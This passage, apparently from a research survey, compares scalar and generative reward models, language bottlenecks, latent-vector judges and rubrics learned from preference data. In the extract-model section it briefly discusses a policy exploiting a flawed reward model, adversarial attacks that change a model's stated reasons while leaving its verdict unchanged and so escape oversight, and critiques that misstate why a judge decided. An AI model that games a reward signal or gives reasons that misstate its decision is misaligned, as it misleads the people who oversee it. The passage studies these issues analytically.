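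Giving the learner the true description of each image concept raised its accuracy from 70% to 78%, so better descriptions would still have left most of the errors. The interpreter was a small network that had learned English from captions with a vocabulary of 30 words. A current language model would know what a semicircle is, but it is harder to say whether it would apply a word like "balanced" the way a particular reader does. These experiments cannot settle that question because they included no concepts of that kind.

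### Language as an extra training signal

The single-description learner uses language in two ways. Learning to write descriptions shapes its image vectors, and at test time its answer must pass through a sentence. Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019), in *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, separated the two. Their model learned to classify images and to predict descriptions from the same vectors, with a combined loss:

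$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}$$

After training, they discarded the part that wrote descriptions and classified new images by their vectors alone. They compared this method with the bottleneck design and with a model that used no language, on the same kind of shape pictures (with four times as many test tasks) and on photographs of birds. In each bird task, the model received one photograph of each of five species that were not in its training data and had to classify a new photograph as one of the five.

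The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the 2017 experiments of Andreas and colleagues and the 2019 experiments of Mu and colleagues.

| Task | No language | Extra signal only | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, 2017 | 64 | 64 | 70 |
| String editing, 2017 | 62 | 59 | 76 |
| Shapes, 2019 | 60.6 | 67.3 | 66.6 |
| Birds, 2019 | 58.0 | 61.2 | 54.0 |

On shapes, using language only during training worked as well as the bottleneck, with a small difference that was within the margin of error. On birds, the bottleneck did worse than using no language, and it needed far more captions to approach that baseline. It had to generate a description of an unfamiliar bird from a single photograph, and some of these descriptions contained false details.

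Mu and colleagues think captions had not helped in 2017 because the Meta+Joint baseline's network for the test picture overfitted. The baseline used a separate network for the example pictures, and only that one learned from captions. Mu and colleagues' own model used the same network for both.

They also damaged the captions to see which aspects of language mattered. For birds, shuffling the words within each caption removed some of the benefit. For shapes, it made little difference, even though shuffling makes "the circle is above the square" indistinguishable from "the square is above the circle". Mu and colleagues suggest that the model could often infer the relation from the examples once it knew which shapes to look for. They also expect that lists of attributes would give similar gains, which weakens the case that the improvement came from expressing a whole concept in a sentence.

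But they did not rerun string editing, where the bottleneck had its largest lead. The results may differ between tasks because an editing rule is easy to put into words and test against five examples, while a bird's appearance is hard to describe from one photograph. A reward model might encounter both kinds of criteria. "The answer must be under 100 words" resembles an editing rule, but what makes a poem good may be hard to describe, like a bird's appearance.

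Using language only in training also loses what made the proposal attractive for oversight. A developer could keep the part that writes descriptions, and Mu and colleagues note that it produces language similar to the bottleneck's, but the classification would not depend on those descriptions.

### Which of several features a learner picks up

If accuracy and length always go together in the answers people prefer, a reward model cannot learn from preference labels which of the two people liked. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations can resolve this kind of ambiguity. Their agents moved around a simulated room with four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. Some also had to predict sentences that described the objects or explained why a choice was right or wrong. A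 program generated these sentences during training, and the agents did not need them at test time.

In the key experiment, the correct object during training was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn full reward by attending to any of them. At test time, one object had the unique colour, another the unique shape and a third the unique texture. Agents trained without explanations mostly chose by colour, the easiest feature to learn. When the training explanations mentioned only one of the three features, agents chose by that feature more than 85% of the time. The rewards were the same in every condition, so the explanations must have caused the difference. Each condition had only three training runs, but the effect was large.

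For reward models, this seems to be the most encouraging of the older results. It suggests that asking annotators for their reasons could influence which feature a reward model learns to score, even if the model never writes a rationale. But the effect works for whichever feature the explanations name. If annotators say they prefer accuracy but actually favour long answers, their stated reasons and their choices would train the model towards different features. The experiment did not test this case, because its rewards fitted all three features perfectly.

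Explanations also helped agents learn tasks they otherwise could not. In one, an agent had three trials to discover which feature of an object earned rewards, using a wand that could change the object's colour, shape or texture. A final trial, worth ten times as much, followed. Agents trained without explanations failed to learn this task, while those trained to predict explanations succeeded most of the time. Explanations unrelated to the scene gave no benefit. Supplying the explanations as inputs did not help either, and could interfere with the gains from predicting them. Lampinen and colleagues add that some subjects may be too complex for simple explanations, and that forcing a system to follow such explanations could do harm. They therefore see an advantage in using language as a training target rather than a constraint.

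The results with text classifiers are less encouraging. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, trained six language models either to give only an answer or to follow it with a rationale, using human-written rationales. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Models can learn a shortcut from the training data for this task, which is to say yes whenever the two sentences share most of their words.

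Rationales made several of the models less dependent on such shortcuts when there were few training examples, but tended to increase that dependence when there were more. The results varied by model and task, and larger models within a family benefited more from rationales. The largest model had only 774 million parameters, so it is unclear whether the results would hold for reward models ten or a hundred times that size. Still, Ross and colleagues show that training on human reasons does not reliably teach a model to decide for those reasons. The good result with coloured objects may have depended on explanations that were always relevant, consistent and correct.

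### Verdicts based on an extract

A bottleneck can also use words from the input instead of new ones. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) studied models in which one part selects an extract from a text and another gives a verdict from that extract alone. They tested whether this protects the verdict from misleading additions, such as "The tea looks horrible" added to a positive review of a beer's appearance. The added sentence might mislead a model that read the whole review, but a good selector would leave it out.

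The table shows percentage scores before and after such additions for an ordinary model that reads everything and for one of the extract models.

| Task | Reads everything | Reads an extract |
|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 |
| Yes/no questions on a text (MultiRC) | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 |
| Finding answers in a text (SQuAD) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 |
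| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 |

Chen and colleagues call the extract models generally more robust on four of the five tasks because their scores fell less. This is a bit generous, since the extract model started lower on MultiRC and SQuAD and so had less room to fall. After the attack, it scored clearly higher on beer reviews, somewhat higher on fact checking, about the same on MultiRC, and lower on the other two.

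The model failed on hotel reviews, where it had to judge cleanliness. When the added sentence was "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", it put the adjective in its extract 98.5% of the time, compared with 50% for "old" or "new". The selector had learned which words matter for cleanliness but not to check whether they described the hotel. A policy trained against a reward model with this flaw would have an incentive to exploit it, for example by describing its own answer as accurate and well sourced. The attacks were mild compared with policy training, because Chen and colleagues did not tailor the added sentences to any particular model's weaknesses.

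Training the selector on extracts that people had marked made scores fall further under attack on all three tasks where such extracts were available. On MultiRC, the selector trained this way included the attack sentence 58.7% of the time, against 35.8% for the one trained without human extracts. Chen and colleagues had more success when they inserted random Wikipedia sentences into the training texts and taught the selector to skip them, which raised fact-checking accuracy under attack from 82.6% to 87.0%.

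An attack can change a model's reasons without changing its verdict. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) found words that changed the selected extract while the prediction stayed the same. Training the models to resist attacks on their predictions did not significantly stabilise the extracts. An overseer who checked only whether the verdicts were stable would miss the change in reasons.

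### Text against vectors since 2025

Comparing a language bottleneck with no bottleneck does not isolate the effect of language, because a bottleneck made of something else might help just as much. In *Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (2026), for example, networks had to represent each input as a set of discrete symbols that were not words. Classifiers that used the symbols generalised better to unseen combinations of properties than classifiers that used the original, tangled representation.

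A cleaner test would give two models the same data and architecture and change only whether their intermediate steps are text or vectors. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, came close to this with a small puzzle. Each problem lists facts of the form "A is B" and asks which of two candidates can be reached from a starting point by chaining the facts. They trained five versions of a four-layer model on 400,000 problems that needed 3 to 6 steps, then tested them on problems that needed 7 to 12.

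One version wrote out a proof before answering. Two others fed their internal vector back into the model for six steps without turning it into words, and one of these then had to answer from the six vectors alone. All three did well on problems of the length they were trained on. On longer problems, the two vector versions did best, with the one that answered from the vectors alone slightly ahead. The proof-writing version did worst of all five, below even a version that answered immediately. When Cheng and Zhang altered the links around the starting point without changing the answer, they found that the proof-writing model often used a shortcut to pick its first step, relying on how many links led into and out of each option, even though its proofs looked like reasoning.

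The result is striking, but the experiment is not a fair test of what Leike and colleagues had in mind, because the models started from random weights and so had none of the general knowledge that makes language useful. The proof-writing version also had to produce longer proofs than any in its training data, while the vector versions always used six steps, which may explain part of the gap. Still, there is a theoretical reason to expect vectors to do well on such puzzles. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) shows that reasoning in vectors can carry out parallel computations more efficiently than writing one token after another.

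The advantage also appears in a more practical task, operating apps through their screens. *iSHIFT* (2025) compares two versions of an agent trained on the same 18,000 or so examples, one that writes its thoughts and one that uses vectors instead. On about 127,000 test examples from a broader dataset, the vector version scored higher in every domain, by roughly 7 to 11 points. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) provides some evidence in favour of text. Models that learned to think in text generalised to held-out facts where ordinary fine-tuning and data augmentation failed, but they were compared with models that did not think before answering, so extra computation could account for the gain.

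Unlike reward modelling, each of these tasks has a correct answer, and the researchers designed the shape, string and treasure tasks so that a short sentence can state the whole concept. People's preferences between answers are noisy and may not fit into a sentence. The small experiments can show that a mechanism is possible, such as an explanation changing which feature a model uses, but not how much it would matter for preferences.

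Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, made the comparison with actual reward models. They trained two kinds of judge on the same 35,612 comparisons, starting from the same language models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Both kinds received two answers and a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. One wrote an assessment of the answers against each criterion before giving its verdict. The other used about a ninth as many steps as the first, and each step produced a weighted mixture of word vectors instead of a word.

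With a majority vote over five attempts, the text judges averaged 67.0% and 68.1% across eight benchmark domains at the two sizes, and the vector judges averaged 67.8% and 69.0%. Nearly all of the difference comes from one benchmark, Focus. Without it, both 8-billion-parameter judges average 66.3%. So writing the assessment in words did not make the verdicts more accurate. The vector judge was also six to seven times faster in the four domains where Yuan and colleagues measured speed. But it had learned by compressing written assessments, so language still contributed to its training, much as it did for the bird classifier.

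The vectors also carried information about the criteria. Yuan and colleagues changed one criterion in the rubric to favour a particular answer, and the judge's preference shifted towards that answer. Inserting the vectors from the changed rubric into a run with the original rubric also shifted the preference. To make the vectors readable, they trained a separate model to turn them back into a written assessment. That model also sees the prompt and both answers, so a convincing assessment could come partly from those rather than from the vectors.

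## Held-out tests of reward models that write reasons

Yuan and colleagues compared two judges that both worked through an assessment before the verdict, one in words and the other in vectors. A scalar reward model has no such stage. If language inside a reward model helps it generalise, a generative reward model should beat a scalar one on held-out benchmarks, whose questions come from sources not used in training.

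Several studies report this result, but a generative reward model usually differs from a scalar one in other ways too. It reads both answers together, and developers can take a vote over many of its samples. They sometimes also build it from a different language model. In comparisons that hold these differences fixed, the evidence that written reasons help is strongest in mathematics, code and logic, and much weaker elsewhere.

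### From a critique to a verdict

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained judges to write a critique of two answers and end with a letter, A or B. In one example, a user asked for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer was "Dolphin and shark", and the other listed sharks, whales and dolphins. An untrained judge praised the longer list for its detail and chose it. After training, the judge still remarked that the short answer lacked detail, but chose it because the user had asked for two species and the other answer named three.

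The same judge could write many different critiques of the same pair. If $x$ stands for the prompt with both answers and $c$ for a critique, the probability that the judge picks A is a sum over every critique it might write:

$$P(A \mid x) = \sum_c \pi(c \mid x)\, \pi(A \mid x, c)$$

A single sample gives the verdict of one critique. A developer can instead sample, say, 32 critiques and take the majority verdict to estimate which answer the whole sum favours. The last factor depends on $x$ as well as $c$, so the verdict need not follow from the critique.

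Preference datasets usually contain labels but no detailed critiques, so the model often learns from critiques it writes itself. The simplest method keeps those whose verdict matched the label and trains the model to imitate them. When Mahan and colleagues tried this, accuracy on test questions from the training dataset stayed at about 67%, where it had started. Using the failures as well worked better. They paired a critique $c^+$ that led to the right verdict with a critique $c^-$ that led to the wrong one, and minimised

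$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(c^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c^+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(c^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where each critique includes its final letter. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, applied to critiques instead of answers. A critique's score is how much more probable it has become since training began.

Reinforcement learning is the other common method. The model writes a critique and a verdict, receives a reward if the verdict matches the human label, and becomes more likely to write critiques like the rewarded ones. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a paper from NVIDIA, uses a reinforcement-learning approach similar to that of DeepSeek-GRM, an earlier generative reward model. When the reward depends only on the verdict, a critique that misstates why the model reached its verdict receives the same reward as an accurate one.

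### The same model with and without reasons

Mahan and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained several judges from one language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 comparisons between answers to general requests. One judge was a scalar reward model, another wrote only the letter of the answer it preferred, and a third wrote reasons before the letter. They tested the judges on UltraFeedback questions held out from training and on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 comparisons that covers chat, safety and reasoning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

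| Judge trained on UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback test | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | about 73–74 | below 78.9 |
| Letter only | about 73–74 | 78.9 |
| Reasons, one sample | 72.1 | 79.2 |
| Reasons, 32 votes | 73.6 | 82.6 |

On familiar questions, writing reasons made no real difference. On RewardBench, the judge that wrote reasons beat the letter-only judge by 3.7 points with 32 votes, but nearly all of that gain came from voting. With one sample it led by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance because each score has a standard error of around 0.7 points. After the second of three training rounds, its single-sample score was 78.5%, slightly below the letter-only judge's.

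The reasons may still have contributed something. A letter-only judge computes the same probabilities every time, so running it 32 times adds no information. Written reasons vary between samples, and voting averages over this variation. But a developer could also get varied verdicts by training several scalar models separately, and the experiment didn't test this.

Voting also corrected only a small share of the errors. If each sample had been right 79% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of 32 would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. It was right only 82.6% of the time, so the samples mostly repeated the same mistakes. The judge with votes beat the best trained judge that wrote no reasons mainly on safety questions, by 91.0% to 81.8%. On the other categories, the letter-only judge did about as well.

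UltraFeedback's labels also come from GPT-4 rather than people, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* points out. This shouldn't favour one kind of judge over another, since all learned from the same labels, but it means the experiment tested how well the judges generalise from GPT-4's preferences.

Writing reasons made a much larger difference when Mahan and colleagues trained on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, code and logic problems. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the judge that wrote reasons scored 87.2% with 32 votes, compared with 70.8% for the letter-only judge. Voting had raised the reason-writing judge's score on the whole benchmark by about 5 points, so it probably explains less than half of the 16-point lead. Both judges started from the same model, trained on the same data and received both answers, so most objections to work in this area do not apply to this comparison.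 The result suggests that writing reasons helped the judge transfer what it had learned to new problems.

Part of the lead exists because training made the letter-only judge worse. The original Llama model, prompted to write reasons but not trained as a judge, scored 76.6% on the same questions. Training with reasons raised that score by about 11 points, while letter-only training lowered it by 6. On RewardBench's other questions, the judge trained with reasons scored 75.0%, below the untrained model's 78.0%. On UltraInteract's own test questions, it scored 90.2%, while the judges without reasons all scored around 94%.

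After this training, the scalar model did worse than chance on RewardBench's reasoning questions. A model that had learned nothing useful would score about 50%, so this one had probably learned to favour some feature that is more common in the rejected answers. That feature may be formatting. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that in RewardBench's mathematics questions, the preferred answers put the result in a box and the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A model that favoured the heading would tend to choose the rejected answers, even without misjudging the mathematics. Mahan and colleagues did not test this explanation, but if it is right, some of the generative judges' lead over the scalar model comes from the benchmark's formatting.

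### Generative models that give no reasons

Not every "generative reward model" writes reasons. The one in *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reads two answers and predicts only the letter A or B. The paper's results show how much a reward model can gain from this format alone.

Predicting a letter is mathematically close to ordinary reward modelling. Let $z_A$ and $z_B$ be the numbers from which the language model computes the probabilities of the two letters. If it considers only these two letters, the loss when A is the better answer is

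$$-\ln \sigma(z_A - z_B)$$

which is the Bradley–Terry loss with $z_A$ and $z_B$ in place of the rewards. The difference is in what the model has read. A scalar reward model scores each answer without seeing the other, while a letter-only model computes both numbers after reading the two together. It also keeps the language model's original output layer and can follow an instruction that explains the task.

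Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 400,000 comparisons. The table shows the reward models' accuracy in per cent on familiar data and on two held-out benchmarks.

| Model | Familiar data | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Scalar, also trained to predict text | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
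| Letter only | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

The letter-only model, which wrote no reasoning, did worse than the scalar model on familiar data but beat it by 5.9 points on RewardBench. Researchers who compared only a scalar model with one that wrote reasons could easily credit this gain to the reasons.

The second row helps explain it. Training the scalar model to also predict the text of answers raised its RewardBench score by 3.3 points and brought it close to the letter-only model on HHH-Alignment. Scalar training may damage general language abilities that help with unfamiliar questions, and practice at predicting text may preserve some of them. But the effect was not reliable. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the same addition lowered the scalar model's RewardBench score from 72.8% to 71.2%.

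GRAM adds two changes to the letter-only model. Before it sees any preference labels, it learns to write two different answers to each prompt. It then learns the labels with label smoothing, which gives the preferred letter a target probability of 0.9 instead of 1. The loss is lowest when $z_A - z_B = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$, so training no longer pushes the two numbers ever further apart. Smoothing alone raised the RewardBench score from 80.0% to 80.7%, so most of the further rise to 85.1% probably needed the practice at writing answers. This practice helped train GRAM much as captions helped train the bird classifier, but GRAM gives its verdict without writing a rationale.

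### Gains in mathematics and code

The experiment in *HelpSteer3-Preference* is closer to the 2018 proposal because its labels came from people. The researchers collected about 40,000 comparisons, with at least three annotators for each, and trained scalar and generative reward models on the same subsets. They tested both kinds of model on RM-Bench rather than RewardBench, because the best models already scored above 95% on RewardBench and its questions had formatting quirks. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with one critique per judgement for the generative models.

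| Training data and model | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, scalar | 73.6 | 82.7 | 66.1 | 91.4 | 78.5 |
| All data, generative | 73.7 | 91.4 | 75.0 | 90.6 | 82.7 |
| Multilingual data, scalar | 86.2 | 82.4 | 66.8 | 94.1 | 82.4 |
| Multilingual data, generative | 77.2 | 91.9 | 74.7 | 92.9 | 84.2 |

The generative models led by 8 to 10 points in mathematics and code. In chat, one was level and the other was 9 points behind, and both were slightly behind in safety. Voting over 32 critiques added 1.3 points to each generative model's overall score, so most of the gain here did not depend on voting.

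The generative models' advantage on mathematics and code may have depended on their starting model. The scalar models started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an ordinary chat model. Generative training failed from that model, so the generative models started from a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron reasoning model. A reasoning model would probably be better at checking mathematics and code whether or not it wrote its judgements in words. Training a scalar reward model from the same Nemotron model would help separate the effect of the starting model from the effect of writing judgements.

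The pattern also depends on what the benchmark counts as a better answer. RM-Bench's mathematics and code questions have correct solutions, and a judge can find a mistake by working through the steps in writing. The chat questions have right answers too, because the designers inserted errors into good answers, sometimes by changing a single word. But detecting a wrong date or name requires factual knowledge, and writing more may not help a judge retrieve it. Neither kind of question tests whether a judge's preferences match people's taste in jokes or stories.

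RM-Bench also measures how easily length and formatting mislead a judge. A comparison is easy when the better answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and hard when the worse one is. Among models trained on the multilingual data, the scalar model's accuracy fell from 86.5% on easy comparisons to 80.0% on hard ones, while the generative model's fell from 90.7% to 75.1%. With all the data, both fell from about 90% to about 72%. So writing a critique did not reliably stop a judge from favouring long, well-formatted answers. The choice of training data affected the size of the drop more for the scalar models than for the generative ones.

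On JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, the generative model's lead over the scalar model varied with the training data. Trained on all the data, it scored 75.1% with one critique, compared with 68.9% for the scalar model. Trained on only the English data, it scored 73.4%, compared with 73.7% for the scalar model, and moved ahead only with 32 votes, at 77.1%.

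The researchers say a single generative judgement can take more than 100 times as much computation as a scalar one, so 32 votes would take more than 3,200 times as much. They consider generative models much less practical for policy training, which needs a very large number of scores, but still useful for small evaluations.

### When written reasons lower accuracy

Training a judge on reasons that support the right verdict doesn't always help it. Mahan and colleagues also gave a model the correct verdict, asked it to explain why that answer was better, and trained a judge on the explanations. On held-out UltraFeedback questions, this judge did as well as the one trained on reasons that had led to a verdict. But on RewardBench, its score with 32 votes fell from 75.8% after one training round to 69.5% after three. That final score is below the untrained judge's, which the paper reports as 75.2%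 in one place and 77.8% in another.

Training on UltraInteract made the contrast sharper. Over three rounds, the judge's accuracy rose from 85.1% to 90.8% on familiar questions but fell from 68.6% to 58.2% on RewardBench, a decline that testing only on familiar questions would have missed.

The researchers suspect that the explanations differed too much from what the judge would write on its own, so it reproduced them on familiar questions but drifted from them on new ones. Another possible cause is the learning rate, which was 20 times as high for this judge as for the others. Larger changes to the weights could have damaged abilities that the original model had. The result is a warning against testing only on familiar data, but it does not establish that explanations written for a known verdict caused the damage.

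Training on GPT-4's reasoning caused similar problems. A judge trained only on GPT-4's reasoning scored 70.5% on RewardBench, while one trained by the same method on its own reasoning scored 77.1%. When the judge used GPT-4's reasoning for the first round and its own for the next two, its score rose from 69.6% to 78.3%. This supports the suspicion that a judge learns better from reasoning that resembles its own, at least for a model of this size.

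Positive results are also harder to interpret when a reward model is trained on another model's critiques. In 2024, Ankner and colleagues introduced "critique-out-loud" reward models, which write a critique and then compute a scalar score. Mahan and colleagues note that this method relies on a separate, stronger model to supply the training critiques. If such a reward model beats an ordinary scalar one, the improvement may come from the extra knowledge in those critiques rather than from writing a critique before scoring.

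A starting model with more training in reasoning does not always produce a better judge, which complicates the lesson from NVIDIA's failed attempt with Llama. Yuan and colleagues included two 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1, a generative reward model that reasons before its verdict, in their tests across eight benchmark domains. The version built on an ordinary Qwen 2.5 chat model averaged 66.4%, while the version built on a model trained on DeepSeek's written reasoning averaged 58.6%.

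Two of the eight domains come from RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench. On its questions about following precise instructions, the two RM-R1 versions scored 35.6% and 23.8%, and the best result was 45.0%, from an 8-billion-parameter text judge with five votes. These were the lowest scores in any domain, so current judges still make many mistakes even when they write reasons. All the judges in this comparison were generative, so the scores don't show whether they would beat scalar models on RewardBench 2.

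### Voting and transfer without words

If written reasons help partly by adding extra steps and varied samples, a judge might get that benefit without writing. The vector judge from Yuan and colleagues was about as accurate as the matched text judge, and it could also produce varied samples because the researchers added random noise to the weights that made up each vector. For the 8-billion-parameter judges, five votes added 2.3 points to the vector judge's single-sample average of 66.7% and 3.1 points to the text judge's 65.0%. Most of the gain from voting therefore did not require words.

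Yuan and colleagues also tested whether their model for turning vectors back into written assessments used the vectors, by training another model that was given only the prompt and both answers. The model with the vectors scored 98.9 out of 100 on recovering whether each criterion was met, partly met or not met, while the one without them scored 40.2. So the first model did not simply infer the assessment from the answers. However, its vectors came from an encoder that was given the original written assessments. The test shows that vectors can store an assessment almost completely, but not that the vectors the judge produces by itself contain a readable assessment.

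Text was more useful than the vectors when another model had to act on the judgement. An 8-billion-parameter model revised 240 answers, fixing 54% of the failed criteria without feedback, 63% with the vectors and 79% with a written assessment. Text reconstructed from the vectors worked about as well, at 80%. The comparison favours text because the revising model had not been trained to use the vectors. Still, it suggests that written reasons can help a model revise answers even when they do not make the verdict more accurate.

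In *Latent Thinking Optimization*, Du, Dong and Ning (2025) make the stronger claim that a reward model that reads vectors can transfer between subjects. They studied Huginn-3.5B, a language model that refines its internal vectors over 32 steps before it writes an answer. Using five sampled answers to each training question, they trained a small classifier to predict from the vectors whether the answer would be correct. Its AUC was close to 1 on new grade-school mathematics problems and about 0.8 on programming problems.

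The researchers then used the classifier to choose among sampled lines of thought. Their method draws several, finds the highest score $r_{\max}$, and accepts a sample with score $r$ with probability

$$e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$$

A small $\beta$ makes the method pick the top-scoring sample almost every time, which is risky if the classifier has scored that sample too highly, while a larger $\beta$ keeps the choices closer to what the model would have produced anyway. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the method raised Huginn's accuracy from 32.6% to 38.5%, compared with 33.3% for majority voting. Asking Huginn to evaluate its own answers in words lowered accuracy to 26.2%, but it is a small model with no training as a judge, so this result is weak evidence about generative reward models.

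A classifier trained only on common-sense questions also improved the choice of answers on three mathematics datasets. Du and colleagues suggest that vectors transfer well because they have the same form in every subject, whereas reward models that work in words often depend on one domain's format. Their main comparisons do not test this directly, because they exclude trained verifiers that read written reasoning, on the grounds that Huginn's thinking contains no text to check.

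This task also differs from reward modelling. Every question in the study has an answer that a program or an answer key can check, and the classifier reads the thinking of the model that is answering. The classifier may have learned to detect when that model's computation has settled on a stable solution, since correct lines of thought tended to converge while incorrect ones were more scattered. Such a signal could carry over from common sense to arithmetic, but it would not show which of two correct answers people prefer.

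## Written criteria learned from preference data

A developer can compress the preference data into one short list of criteria and prompt a language model to apply that list to every answer. This is the single-description design with a modern language model as the fixed interpreter. The generative judges in the tests above instead wrote new reasons for each pair of answers, or gave none. With a fixed list, people can read everything the judge learned from the preference data, but its verdicts also reflect preferences from its earlier training.

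### From comparisons to principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treated this as a compression problem. They look for the list $c$ of at most $n$ principles that maximises

$$\text{agreement}\big(p_o,\; p_M(c)\big)$$

where $p_o$ stands for the original choices and $p_M(c)$ for the choices that a language model $M$ makes when prompted with the list. The name comes from constitutional AI, in which developers write the principles and a model uses them to give feedback. Here the feedback comes first and the algorithm works back to the principles.

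A language model reads one comparison at a time, together with the human choice, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". This produces many near-duplicates, so the algorithm turns the principles into vectors, clusters similar ones and keeps one at random from each cluster. The language model then checks each remaining principle against every training comparison and marks which answer the principle favours, or that it is irrelevant. A principle that matches 40 human choices, contradicts 15 and is irrelevant to 10 has a net score of 40 − 15 = 25. The algorithm drops principles that contradict more choices than they match or that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons, and the $n$ with the highest net scores become the list.

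In the proposal step, a model has to justify a choice that someone has already made, which can lead it to rationalise. The testing step guards against this by checking whether a principle invented to explain one choice also predicts others. When Findeis and colleagues removed testing and filtering, agreement fell on every dataset.

Their main experiment used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 comparisons, each labelled by four people. They extracted a list of criteria from 65 comparisons and tested it on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with people about as often with the list as without it. This is weak evidence about whether the list works, because GPT-4o already shares most of these preferences and could have ignored it. They therefore flipped all the labels, so that the worse answer counted as the better one, and extracted new lists. GPT-4o agreed with the flipped labels 27% of the time without a list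 and 66% with one. When they extracted lists from 324 comparisons and tested them on the other 324, the figures were 34% and 61%.

So the lists changed the verdicts but did not capture everything in the data. Assuming no ties, reversing GPT-4o's usual verdicts would have matched about 73% of the flipped labels in the small experiment and 66% in the large one, more than the lists matched.

The lists can also expose biases. Findeis and colleagues tested a principle that favours the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" on 5,115 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers. The principle applied to 97% of the comparisons and matched the user's choice in 57% of those. A developer would want to know this before training a reward model on the data. But this result does not prove that users chose answers for their length. Findeis and colleagues point out that the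 principles only correlate with the choices, and that several different lists may fit them equally well.

### Seventy comparisons against 26 million

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, extracted a rubric from just 70 comparisons in the HelpSteer3 preference data. For each comparison, a language model wrote criteria to explain the human choice. A judge then applied them to the same two answers, and if it picked the wrong one, the model revised the criteria, up to ten times. By the end, 95.8% of the comparisons had criteria that reproduced the human choice. Criteria that describe a quirk of the winning answer would also pass this check, so the figure is limited evidence that the criteria explain people's choices.

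To shorten the resulting pile of criteria, the method selects a varied subset. It represents each criterion as a vector and looks for a set $R$ with a high coding rate:

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\det\!\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}\,E^\top E\right)$$

The columns of $E$ are the vectors, $|R|$ is the number of criteria, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant that Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. A single criterion with a vector of length 1 has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding a duplicate leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding a criterion with a perpendicular vector raises it to 1.10. The method stopped after 70 comparisons because new criteria no longer raised the rate. This shows only that the model had stopped writing sufficiently different criteria, not that a compact set of criteria governs human preferences, as Xie and colleagues conclude.

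The final rubric has five headings, covering factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clarity, completeness, and faithfulness to the context or story. Each heading has more specific checks. The table shows percentage accuracy on RewardBench 2 and the average across four benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a family of conventionally trained reward models.

| Judge or reward model | RewardBench 2 | Four benchmarks |
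|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no list | 74.4 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, handwritten Arena-Hard prompt | 78.9 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, Inverse Constitutional AI list | 79.7 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, rubric from 70 comparisons | 80.9 | 84.6 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 82.0 |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 86.5 | 90.9 |

Xie and colleagues emphasise that their rubric, learned from 70 comparisons, beat the Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B, which was trained on 26 million. This contrast greatly overstates how much 70 comparisons can teach, because Qwen3-8B without any rubric was already within 4 points of that Skywork model on RewardBench 2, helped by written reasoning and a vote over ten attempts. A rubric can direct abilities that the model applying it already has, but it cannot supply missing ones. With the weaker Llama 3.1 8B, the same rubric raised the RewardBench 2 score only from 43.8% to 45.4%,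 while the Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B reached 86.5%.

It is also unclear how much the preference data contributed. With the larger Qwen3-32B as the judge, the handwritten prompt scored 83.2% on RewardBench 2 and the learned rubric scored 82.3%. Averaged over the four benchmarks, however, the rubric beat the handwritten prompt by 0.8 to 3.3 points with all six judges in the study.

The rubrics transferred well to other data. A rubric extracted from GPT-4's preferences in UltraFeedback did almost as well as the one from human preferences (80.5% against 80.9% with Qwen3-8B). On RM-Bench, the human-derived rubric improved Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 6.6 points in chat, 2.6 in mathematics and 2.1 in code, although it came only from general conversations. On the hard chat comparisons, where the worse answer is longer or more heavily formatted, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 50.9%, which is still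 only about chance level.

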